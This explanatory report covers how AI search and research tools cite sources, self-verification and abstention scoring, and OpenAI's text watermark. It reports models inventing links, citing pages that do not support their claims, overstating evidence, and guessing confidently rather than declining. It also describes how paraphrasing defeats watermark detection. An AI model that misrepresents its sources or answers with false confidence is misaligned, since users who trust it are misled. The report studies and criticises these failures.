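The answer looks better than this because 80% of its claims have a link. Removing the three bad links would raise precision to 100% and leave recall at 60%. Keeping only one good link would also give 100% precision, but recall would fall to 10%. A company could therefore advertise excellent precision for a tool that rarely cites anything. Neither score measures whether a claim is true, since a departure time copied correctly from an outdated timetable still counts as supported.

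Both measures also depend on who or what decides whether a page supports a claim. Checking by hand is slow and expensive, so many audits use a language model or another automated checker. Goo and colleagues ran five checkers on the same answers, and the share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%. They then tested the checkers on 208 human-labelled examples. The most lenient checker wrongly flagged 10% of the good citations and let through 46% of the bad ones. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, let through only 8% of the bad ones but wrongly flagged 54% of the good ones. Rates from audits with different checkers are therefore not comparable, and a high failure rate may partly reflect a strict checker.

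### When products search and show links

A system that answers from memory has no page to link to, so the user's chance of getting a source depends on when the product searches. Perplexity, which calls itself an "answer engine", built its product around web search. OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a chatbot that answered from its training, and added search in 2024.

Google decides for its users when to show an AI Overview, a generated summary above the ordinary search results. For *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran 11,372 queries in each of seven countries. Google showed an AI result for 49% of questions but only 4% of navigational searches, in which the user is looking for a particular website. The rate was 51% for health, 5% for shopping and 1% for Covid. The default can therefore vary widely within one product, though Google may have changed these rates since.

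Developers who build on these models have more control over what their users see. A model's programming interface returns links as data, in a format that differs between companies. The developer then builds the screen and can leave the links out unless the model provider's terms forbid it. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's interface has a Citations feature that identifies the exact characters in a document that a statement relies on. A developer could use it to highlight the supporting sentence so that readers don't have to search a long page.

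Audits reveal little about how AI search and research tools cite sources by default, because researchers often ask for sources or configure the system to provide them. Onweller and colleagues, for example, told their agent how to format citations and required it to do a minimum amount of searching. An ordinary user who doesn't ask for sources may get fewer.

### What audits of news answers found

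In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University published *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, an early comparison of eight AI search tools. The researchers gave each tool an excerpt from a news article and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They used ten articles from each of 20 publishers, for 1,600 queries in total, according to Search Engine Land. Nolan (2025) reported in *AI search engines are confidently wrong more than half the time* that the tools were wrong more than 60% of the time and rarely indicated uncertainty. Few people use AI search to identify a paragraph they already have, so the test is weak evidence about everyday questions. But each query had one right answer, which left less room for disagreement about the scoring.

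In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a study of how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answer ordinary news questions. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded almost 3,000 answers in 14 languages for accuracy, sourcing, context, editorialising and the separation of fact from opinion.

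AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports at least one significant problem in 45% of the assistants' answers and serious sourcing problems, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, in 31%. Major accuracy problems affected 20%, according to the EBU's press release (2025), so at least 11% of the answers had serious sourcing problems without major accuracy problems. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing.

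The broadcasters were not neutral. They were judging how AI companies treat journalism, including the broadcasters' own, and they want those companies to change. The full BBC/EBU report does describe improvements since an earlier BBC study, though the two studies aren't directly comparable.

In July 2026, the EBU was still citing its October 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). PBC, a Polish readership research organisation, had meanwhile repeated the study in Polish. Markowska (2026) reports in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* ("How artificial intelligence distorts the news") that PBC presented similar results in January.

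A smaller test produced worse results. Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, spent September 2025 asking seven chatbots for the day's five most important events in Quebec, with a link to an article about each. Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News* reports that only 311 of the 839 links led to an article, and that the chatbot described the article accurately in 142 cases, or 17% of all the links. Roy graded the answers himself and covered one province, so the figure may not hold for news elsewhere.

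### Citations in deep-research reports

Rao and colleagues found that the number of links in a deep-research report was a poor guide to the quality of those links. These reports contain far more links than ordinary answers, which makes them look thorough. Google's deep research agent, then based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced 113 links per question and apparently invented 13.3% of them, while OpenAI's agent produced 41 and invented 3.5%.

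Dead links are easy to detect. Rao and colleagues wrote an 83-line program that checks whether a link works, and let three models use it to correct their citations before answering. The share of dead links fell from 5–16% to less than 1%. Such a program costs little to run, although the models need extra steps to replace the links it rejects. Immature technology and running costs are therefore not convincing reasons for a commercial product to give its users dead links.

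A working link may still lead to a page that does not support the claim. Onweller and colleagues at the consultancy PwC tested 14 models on 130 research questions. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to a relevant page, but the page supported the claim in only 39% to 77% of cases, depending on the model. A reader who opens a link and checks only that the page is on topic may trust an unsupported claim more than before.

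Citations became less accurate when Onweller and colleagues let the models search more. As they raised the limit from 2 tool calls to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. They suspect that models confuse facts when they combine many pages. Their method may also have lowered the scores, because their software treated each link as the source for all the unlinked sentences before it in the same passage, though the model may have cited it for only some of them.

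AI models can also cite real scientific papers that don't fully support their claims. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 references to real papers that three models gave in answers to biomedical questions. A language model used as a judge rated 37% of the cited papers as supporting the claim, 47% as supporting part of it and 16% as the wrong paper. The model was given only titles and abstracts, so it may have missed support elsewhere in the papers.

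A claim with a supporting source can still mislead if the report leaves out the evidence against it. In October 2026, Singha Roy and colleagues published an audit of this problem, which they call smoothing. A claim is smoothed if it is stronger or broader than the cited documents together justify. One report concluded that a newer way of generating images looked more promising than the method behind Stable Diffusion, an image generator. In a cited paper, people preferred the newer system's images, but the system scored lower on a standard test. A checker that looks for a single supporting passage would approve the claim.

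For each main conclusion in a report, Singha Roy and colleagues had one AI agent search the cited documents for supporting evidence and another search them for counter-evidence and qualifications. A model then graded the conclusion from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted it as materially misleading if it scored 3 or more. The table shows how often each system reached that level across four sets of research questions.

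| System | Share of conclusions materially stronger than their sources |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 25–27% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with web search | 23–32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 45–54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 46–60% |
| DR Tulu, an open research agent | 59–69% |
| QUEST, an open research agent | 55–73% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% |

Singha Roy and colleagues found that reading the full documents can reduce smoothing. But Luna opened only a fifth of the pages it cited and still did better than most of the other systems, so the amount a system reads can't explain all the differences. The percentages also depend on a model's judgment, and an agent told to find counter-evidence will often find some. Comparing the systems is more informative than looking at any single figure, because they all took the same test.

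### How often people open the links

A citation can reveal a mistake only if somebody opens it. The Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in 2025 for *Google users are less likely to click on links*. According to the results quoted in Pixel Envy's *Google A.I. Summaries and Search Traffic*, people clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when Google showed an AI summary and in 15% when it did not. They clicked a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits. If 1,000 people saw a summary with one bad citation, about ten would click a link in it, and not all of them would choose the bad one.

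Google objected that Pew had used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land. The study covered 68,879 searches, but it wasn't an experiment, and Li and Aral's figures suggest that searches with and without summaries aren't directly comparable. Google rarely shows a summary to people who are looking for a particular website, and those people nearly always want to click. The gap between 8% and 15% therefore probably overstates how many clicks the summaries prevent. This comparison problem doesn't affect the 1% figure, which matters more for citations.

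Chatbot users may open links more often. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, participants checked citations for 9.8% of the answers that had them, although 42% of participants checked at least once. Reeves (2026) reports that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, a comment piece for the journalism trade publication Press Gazette. These figures are compatible because someone who opens a link once a month can truthfully say they click through.

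### Whether links make people trust wrong answers

If few people open the links, citations might make AI answers more persuasive without making them more accurate. To test this, Li and Aral randomly assigned a representative sample of 4,927 US adults to see AI search answers with or without links. Links increased trust, and invalid or invented links increased it as much as valid ones. The effect was statistically significant for only three of the nine topics, including inflation, but not for vaccines or gun control.

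Ding and colleagues got a slightly different result with 303 participants who asked their own questions. Participants trusted answers with random citations more than answers with none, but less than answers with relevant ones. The random citations were links from other participants' questions, so their addresses may have looked obviously wrong to anyone who checked. Participants trusted answers with one citation about as much as answers with five.

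*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), by contrast, found in experiments that sources made people less likely to rely on incorrect answers and more likely to rely on correct ones. Links also led Li and Aral's participants to click more and spend longer evaluating the results. Citations can therefore improve a reader's judgment if the sources are real and the reader looks at them. The objection is a reason to check links before showing them rather than to remove them.

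### What links bring AI companies and what they cost

These experiments help explain why companies add links more readily than they check them. A link increases users' trust even if they don't click it. Checking that the linked page supports the claim takes computing power and time, and most users would never notice the difference. A company can therefore get much of the commercial benefit of citations without making them accurate. No internal document shows that a company reasoned this way, but these incentives would produce products with many working links and many unsupported claims.

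Li and Aral also tested a feature that colours parts of an answer according to how confident the model is. The highlighting reduced trust, even when some of it marked high confidence. A company that chose features by how much users trust the product would add links and leave out the highlighting, even if the links were invented and the highlighting was accurate. Li and Aral point out that only search companies can run such experiments on real users, and they doubt that the companies would publish the results.

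Searching also costs money and delays the answer, so a company has a reason to let its product answer simple questions from memory. But companies could reduce some of this cost without making citations worse. In Onweller and colleagues' tests, both models cited most accurately when they made the fewest tool calls. A short search may miss important evidence, though. Customers comparing two research tools can also more easily tell which report is longer than which is correct.

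Links can also send users away, which matters to a company that earns money from advertising or wants users to keep asking questions. At a click rate of 1%, the loss is small. The low rate also means that most users won't find out when a source contradicts the answer, which limits the company's risk. The risk is greater in professional work, where someone with a reason to check every reference may do so, as happened in *Mata v. Avianca*.

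### What publishers want from links

Publishers want readers, and payment when an AI answer replaces a visit. They expect to lose 43% of their search traffic over three years, according to *Revealed*, a 2026 press release from the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank. In return, they can offer AI companies the use of their brands. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026), a Press Gazette article, describes a survey in which people's trust in AI answers depended on the news brands cited. Press Gazette's readers have an interest in that conclusion, but it fits the experiments on links and trust.

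Commercial agreements influence which sources users see. IPPR analysed four AI tools' answers to news questions. ChatGPT used the Guardian, which has a licensing agreement with OpenAI, in 58% of its answers. The BBC, which has tried to block AI companies from using its content, didn't appear in ChatGPT's answers, but Google's AI Overviews used it for 52.5% of the questions. A user who sees a Guardian link in ChatGPT can't tell whether it is there because it was the best source, because OpenAI had a licence or because the BBC was unavailable.

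*CITECHOICE* (2026) compared pairs of documents that contained the same evidence and found that a document's rank changed its chance of being cited by almost ten percentage points in one analysis. Publishers therefore have a reason to compete for a high rank, as they already do in ordinary search, even if this does not make their articles more accurate.

IPPR wants AI companies to pay for news through collective licences, which would each cover many publishers. This could bring smaller outlets into AI answers and compensate them for lost visits, but it wouldn't make the citations more accurate, because a publisher can collect a fee or gain a visitor even when its article doesn't support the claim. IPPR also proposes standard "nutrition labels" on AI news to explain where an answer came from and what shaped it. These would do more for readers than licences would, although labels, like links,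 help only the people who read them.

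## Self-verification and the cost of checking an answer

Links leave the checking to readers, who rarely do it. With self-verification, the product checks each answer before anyone sees it. Most methods add to the cost of every answer, and most are poor at catching errors that the model makes every time it gets the same question.

### How a system checks an answer

Language models choose words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. A method called self-consistency generates several answers and keeps the most common one. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) describes a version for factual questions. The model first gives its most likely answer, then several more with extra randomness. A judging step checks whether each of these names the same person, place or thing as the first answer. If at least half do, the system returns the first answer, and otherwise it abstains.

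Early gains on reasoning problems were typically 10 to 20 percentage points, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Those figures come from research published in 2022, which tested models including GPT-3.

A system can also draft an answer, list questions that would test it, and answer each one separately. Suppose a draft biography says a chemist won a prize in 1987. The system prompts the model for the year again in a new conversation that leaves out the draft, because a model given "1987" is likely to repeat it. If the two years differ, at least one of them is wrong. But if the model learned the wrong year in training, it will probably give it both times.

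A third method uses a critic, a model that reviews the answer and accepts or rejects it. The critic can be the same model with new instructions, but *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models. The study tested this with six models' wrong answers to questions about medical images, and the judging models were not told which model had produced each answer. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each model was in general.

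Coding agents can run tests, which compare what a program does with what it should do. The result comes from outside the model, so a persuasive explanation can't turn a failed test into a pass. However, tests miss errors in cases that nobody thought to test. If an agent writes both the program and the tests, it can put the same misunderstanding into both. For example, an agent that wrongly believes orders of exactly €100 qualify for a discount may write a test that expects the discount.

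A system can decline to answer when a check fails. A model with a usable estimate of its own confidence can also decline without a separate check, but this does not catch errors it makes confidently.

### Errors that a model repeats

For *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model had answered wrongly and generated 15 more answers to each. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 answers repeated it. Larger models made about as many self-consistent errors as smaller ones, or slightly more, but far fewer other errors. One detector, which looks for disagreement between answers, scored 0.46 on one model's self-consistent errors and 0.88 on its other errors. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

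Newer models that reason step by step before answering may make this worse. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two sizes of Qwen3, an open model that can answer with or without reasoning. In all ten comparisons, reasoning made two wrong answers to the same problem more likely to match. On one set of 500 maths problems, the probability rose from 30% to 49% for the larger model.

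Choosing the most common of several answers can select a wrong one if enough of the errors match. For example, if four of ten answers are right, the right answer wins by four votes to one when the six wrong answers are all different, but loses by six votes to four when they are all the same.

The overall damage in Althoubi's experiment was small, because reasoning also reduced the models' errors and left fewer problems for a vote to decide. Althoubi also tried seven ways of giving confident answers more weight, on eight models and five sets of problems, but none of the 280 combinations was reliably better than a simple majority vote.

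*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that models that applied medical concepts more consistently were also more vulnerable to a set of known medical mistakes. A hospital that picked the most consistent model could therefore end up with one that is more prone to these mistakes.

A critic from a different model family is more promising. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of cases. This protection requires a developer to run a second model, possibly a competitor's.

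Checking can also ruin good answers. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that when models checked and corrected their own work, they broke more answers than they fixed. Suppose 80 out of 100 answers are right, and the check flags 12 of the 20 wrong answers and 12 of the 80 right ones. If rewriting the flagged answers fixes four of the wrong ones but spoils six of the right ones, the system ends up with 78 right answers.

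The position paper *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which the gains from self-correction disappeared once the model lost outside feedback. Training may help, though. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models became much better at finding errors, including other models' errors, after training on that task.

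### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Abstention uses the least computing power of these methods, because "I don't know" takes less to generate than a made-up answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, propose a reason why models don't abstain more often in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025).

Language models give wrong answers partly because some facts have no pattern they can learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a newly trained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to admit when it doesn't know a birthday. But developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday therefore has a 1 in 365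 chance of earning a point, while abstaining has none. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one could give partial credit.

Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. They choose a confidence threshold, t, and set the penalty at t/(1−t) points. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is:

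p − (1−p) × t/(1−t)

Answering is better than abstaining when p − (1−p)t/(1−t) > 0. Multiplying by (1−t) and rearranging gives p(1−t) > (1−p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The model should therefore answer only when its confidence p exceeds the threshold t.

With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty as two, which doesn't match its formula.) At 80% confidence, a model's expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 60% confidence, its expected score is −0.6 points, so it should abstain.

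The scoring rule can reverse a ranking of models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The last three rows of the table below apply different penalties to OpenAI's figures.

| Result per 100 questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22 | 24 |
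| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| Declined | 52 | 1 |
| Score with no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Score with a one-point penalty | −4 | −51 |
| Score with a three-point penalty | −56 | −201 |

The older o4-mini scores higher when wrong answers carry no penalty, although it gave almost three times as many of them as the newer model. With either penalty, both models score below zero, which is what a model would score by declining every question. Even the model with fewer wrong answers was right on only 46% of the questions it answered.

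It is less clear that models will follow a stated threshold. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) developed the proposal in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*). *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that the four leading models in its case study abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four would still have scored better by never answering.

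Moon tested small open models and found that they barely responded to the threshold. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Because the models responded to the wording and not the stakes, a higher abstention rate doesn't prove that a model abstains when it should.

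Developers can also reward models during training for declining to answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for this significantly reduced wrong answers without badly hurting performance, particularly in larger models.

### Whether benchmarks and products have changed

One prominent ranking has changed its scoring. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, launched AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of 6,000 specialist questions. A model's score is roughly its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer neither adds nor subtracts points. This matches a 50% confidence threshold in Kalai and colleagues' scheme.

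Artificial Analysis also added the benchmark to its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one ranking. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, the same update removed MMLU-Pro, which Kalai and colleagues had criticised, but a later version of the index still included Humanity's Last Exam, which they had also criticised. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that four older benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, still give no credit for abstaining.

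OpenAI's products didn't immediately follow its researchers' advice. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, got 57% of the AA-Omniscience questions right, the highest share at the time. When it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 86% of the time, compared with 36% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, according to TokenFeed's *GPT-5.5 tops the charts, invents 86% of what it knows*. TokenFeed is a minor outlet, but its figure is consistent with the official score. If GPT-5.5 gave wrong answers to 86% of the remaining 43% of questions, it got 37% of all questions wrong. Subtracting that from the 57% it got right gives 20, the score that Artificial Analysis published. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 26, which, together with its 36% rate, implies that it got fewer questions right but guessed much less.

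Scores on AA-Omniscience have risen since its launch, when only four of 40 models scored above zero and the best scored 13 (The Decoder, *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the September 2026 edition with 44 (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience*). In November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 on a revised version of the benchmark (Tom's Hardware, *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, 2026).

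Some of this improvement comes from broader knowledge, but Carbon also rarely gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that it did so in 4.2% of such cases. If Artificial Analysis did not change its definitions, Carbon got about 56% of the questions right and 2% wrong, and left about 42% unanswered or only partly answered.

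Google DeepMind has also published a benchmark called Humanity's First Exam, which measures the share of easy questions a model gets right every time. Unlike a single accuracy score, it penalizes a model that gets a simple sum right only nine times out of ten. The best model, from a competitor, scored 92.4% (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*).

### When a check is worth its cost

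Better scoring gives developers a reason to train more careful models. Whether a product should also run a separate check depends on what the check costs and how much harm it prevents. A simple model uses six quantities:

- e is the share of answers that are wrong;
- d is the share of those errors that the check catches;
- L is the loss from each error that reaches the user;
- k is the cost of running the check once;
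- f is the check's false-positive rate;
- F is the cost of each false flag, such as a needless rewrite or a user who goes without a correct answer.

The check prevents an average loss of e·d·L per answer. It costs k, plus the cost of false flags on the right answers. It is worth having when:

e·d·L > k + (1−e)·f·F

Suppose a hypothetical AI product gets 5% of its answers wrong, and each error costs the user $2. Checking an answer costs $0.02. The check catches 60% of errors and wrongly flags 2% of right answers, and each false flag costs $0.05. It prevents an average of $0.06 of losses per answer (0.05 × 0.6 × $2) and costs about $0.021 ($0.02 + 0.95 × 0.02 × $0.05), so it is worth having.

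If the vendor pays for the check but bears only a share, s, of the loss, it compares s·e·d·L with the cost of the check and gains only if s is above about 35%. A vendor that bears a quarter of the loss, through refunds and lost customers, would spend $0.021 to save $0.015. It would therefore leave the check out, even though its users would gain far more than the check costs.

The table changes one number at a time.

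| Change to the example | Loss prevented per answer | Cost per answer | Share of the loss at which the vendor gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.06 | $0.021 | Above 35% |
| An error costs $200 | $6.00 | $0.021 | Above 0.35% |
| An error costs $0.20 | $0.006 | $0.021 | Never |
| Only 1% of answers are wrong | $0.012 | $0.021 | Never |
| The check catches 20% of errors | $0.02 | $0.021 | Never |
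| The check costs $0.002 | $0.06 | $0.003 | Above 5% |

A check can therefore stop being worth its cost when the model becomes more accurate, even though each remaining error does as much harm as before. Self-consistent errors have a similar effect because they reduce the share of errors that the check catches.

The model leaves out some commercial considerations. A vendor that charges for computing power can pass on the cost of checking to customers and may even profit from it. Customers might also pay more for checked answers, but they can't easily tell whether an answer was checked or how well.

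### How price and response time affect checking

The cost of sampling depends heavily on how long the answers are. xAI's Grok 4.20 cost up to $6 per million tokens (the word fragments models process), according to The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin*. At that price, seven extra answers of 500 tokens each would cost $0.021, about the same as the check in the example. If the model also wrote 10,000 tokens of reasoning for each answer, they would cost about $0.44. With the other numbers unchanged, an error would have to cost about $15 for that check to be worthwhile.

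Some methods also take longer than others. A system can generate eight answers at the same time, so the user waits only for the slowest one and the comparison. A critic can't start until the draft is finished, and each rewrite adds another wait. A few extra seconds hardly matter for a research report that takes several minutes, but they would be annoying in a conversation.

Vendors can let customers choose between faster and slower versions of a model. xAI sold Grok 4.20 to developers in three versions: without reasoning, with reasoning, and with several agents working together. A developer could use the quick version for casual questions and a slower one where mistakes matter more. The people who use the developer's app may never know which version they got.

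### Which products have good reasons to check

The case for self-checking is strongest for coding agents. Tests are often already available, and a programmer may notice a broken program within minutes. Accuracy scores also reward checking. SWE-bench, a popular coding benchmark, marks a solution as correct if it passes the tests, so an agent that runs tests and fixes its mistakes should score higher. But one safeguard can still interfere with another. For example, GitHub's approval step delays automated tests of its Copilot agent's changes.

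Research tools can check their work against outside documents. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, which tests models in conversations about law, medicine, research and programming. Claude Opus 4.5 made things up in about 60% of cases without web search and 30% with it. On research questions, search reduced faulty references from 39% to 7%, but in 30% of cases the model still added details that its sources didn't support. A critic in a research tool therefore needs to compare each claim with its source.

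Errors can be far more expensive in legal work. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which specialised legal tools hallucinated in 17% to 34% of queries, despite retrieving documents. According to Voss, a public tracker had listed 1,598 US court cases with citations made up by AI by June 2026, up from about 200 a year earlier. In one case, the court ordered lawyers to pay more than $110,000.

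Under the model above, losses that large should lead a legal vendor to add checks even if it bears only a tiny share of them. A database search is enough to confirm that a case exists, but checking that the case supports an argument is much harder, so the remaining errors may be ones that existing checks rarely catch. Legal tools also aren't responsible for all the court cases, since lawyers use general chatbots too, as in *Mata v. Avianca*.

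Vendors of general chatbots have the weakest reason to check every answer. Wrong answers to most questions do little harm, and the vendor may not know which ones would do serious harm. Someone who asks about a drug dose may be writing a crime novel or treating a child. Training a model to abstain is attractive because it adds no separate check to each answer. A vendor could also save its expensive checks for subjects such as medicine and law, but it might then miss a serious error on another subject.

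### Whether users would abandon a cautious chatbot

A common objection to abstention is that people would stop using a chatbot that often said "I don't know". This is obviously right at the extreme. Kate Soule, who manages IBM's Granite models, points out in IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations* that a model that never answers isn't useful. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest hallucination rate in the September edition of AA-Omniscience, at 1%, because it almost never guessed wrongly when it lacked the right answer. Few people would choose it for its low hallucination rate.

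Some evidence suggests that users also dislike milder signs of doubt. Li and Aral found that confidence highlighting reduced trust in AI search answers. A vendor could reasonably worry that admitting ignorance would have a similar effect, especially if a competitor's chatbot always sounded sure.

Companies already sell models that often decline to answer questions on difficult tests. *KGHaluBench* (2026) found that GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of its questions. Gemini 4 Carbon appears to leave about two fifths of the AA-Omniscience questions without a full answer. Tom's Hardware suggests that its low hallucination rate could be a significant selling point with governments and institutions, which may value caution more than the average chatbot user.

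None of this evidence measures whether people leave. But the objection probably exaggerates how often they would see "I don't know", because benchmark questions are much harder than most everyday ones. If a chatbot can answer 95% of its users' questions, it needs to decline only one in twenty. *KGHaluBench* also recommends that models tell users where to find reliable information, so a chatbot that doesn't know when the last train leaves could refer them to the operator's timetable.

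## The text watermark OpenAI built and did not release

A text watermark is a hidden pattern that lets software recognise AI-written text. It mainly helps people other than the user, such as a teacher marking an essay, and some users would rather not have it. OpenAI had a working watermark for ChatGPT by about 2023, but it did not announce one for ChatGPT's text until October 2026, and then only for the European Union, where the law requires it.

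### How a secret rule marks the text

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, then uses a random number to choose one. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and…", where the next word could be "overcast" or "grey" and most readers won't care which. A watermarking system replaces the random number with one calculated from a secret key and the last few words. The choices still look random to a reader, but anyone with the key can check whether they fit the pattern. The system adds no hidden characters, so the pattern survives copying and pasting.

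*An Entropy-based Text Watermarking Detection Method* (2024) describes a version that is easier to picture. At each step, the system uses a key to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then makes the green words slightly more likely. A detector with the same key reconstructs the lists and counts the green words.

Developers can balance the keys so that the watermark doesn't favour particular words overall. Li Xiang, first author of the technical report on OpenAI's current method, gives an example in Fan's interview *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* ("AI writing begins to carry a secret code"; 樊, 2026). Suppose a model is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". Half of the keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Across all the keys, each word still has a 50% chance. But any single key makes one word more likely than the other, so a strong watermark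 can make repeated answers to the same question more alike.

Watermarking has few other drawbacks. Anthropic and OpenAI both report a negligible effect on speed. Google DeepMind watermarked some of Gemini's live answers and found no statistically significant change in users' ratings. Speed and writing quality are therefore poor explanations for leaving a watermark out.

### A worked example of the test

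Suppose half of the vocabulary is green at each step. A person who doesn't know the key will choose green words about half the time. Suppose also that the watermark raises the share to 60%. If a text has n words and G of them are green, the detector calculates:

z = (G − n/2) ÷ (√n/2)

The result, z, is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds the average expected by chance. If the detector flags texts with a z above about 2.33, it will wrongly flag about 1% of unmarked texts. In marked text, G averages 0.6n, so z averages 0.2√n.

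| Length in words | Average green words, unmarked text | Average green words, marked text | Green words needed for a flag | Marked texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 30 | 34 | 16% |
| 200 | 100 | 120 | 117 | 69% |
| 400 | 200 | 240 | 224 | 95% |

The watermark is harder to detect in short texts because chance affects the share of green words more. A marked text of 50 words has 30 green words on average, but an unmarked one has at least that many about one time in ten. Doubling the average z takes four times as much text.

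Predictable text is hard to watermark for a similar reason. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the model has to write "Mathematica", whichever list the word is on. Computer code and mathematics have many such words. If half of the words in a text leave no choice, the green share falls from 60% to 55%, and the detector needs four times as much text to reach the same average z. In *EntroBench*, Qin, Tu and colleagues tested eight watermarking methods and found that they had trouble performing consistently across more and less predictable text.

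A detector also has to balance missed texts against false accusations. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a university that checked 10,000 essays written without AI would wrongly flag about 100 of them. The university could set a stricter threshold that would wrongly flag only one unmarked text in a million, but the detector in the example would then catch only about 22% of marked 400-word texts.

OpenAI's published results for its current method, textGrain, show the same effects. At a target false-positive rate of 1%, the detector caught about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages on subjects such as psychology, but noticeably fewer on mathematics. Cybernews' *OpenAI will watermark ChatGPT texts in EU, but there's a catch* reports that changing a tenth of the words cut detection from 92% to 66%, and changing a quarter cut it to 17%. Changing one word can also disturb the pattern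 in the next few words, because the rule at each step depends on the words before it.

### What OpenAI had ready in 2024

In August 2024, Deepa Seetharaman and Matt Barnum reported in the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had debated a text watermark for roughly two years and had been able to release it for about a year. A person familiar with the project told them, "It's just a matter of pressing a button" (quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*). Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who spent two years on safety research at OpenAI, started the work.

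According to The Decoder's *OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector* (2024), the Journal reported that the method was 99.9% effective, given enough text. That is plausible but less impressive than it sounds, because even the modest watermark in the example above would reach a 99.9% catch rate at about 720 words. The Decoder's account omits the length of the texts and the false-positive rate, so the figure can't show how well the detector would have worked on a typical school essay.

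Willison (2024), in *There's a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT*, quotes the Journal's account of two OpenAI surveys from April 2023. In a commissioned worldwide survey, people supported an AI detection tool by four to one. In a survey of ChatGPT users, 69% expected such technology to lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't.

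The two surveys asked different groups. The public would gain from knowing what a machine wrote, while ChatGPT users would risk being caught or wrongly accused. The 30% figure also reflects only what users said they would do, and people often threaten to leave a product and then stay. Some press accounts exaggerated the figure. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has built a text watermarking method to detect ChatGPT-written content* says 30% would probably switch to a rival, but the quoted passage mentions only using ChatGPT less.

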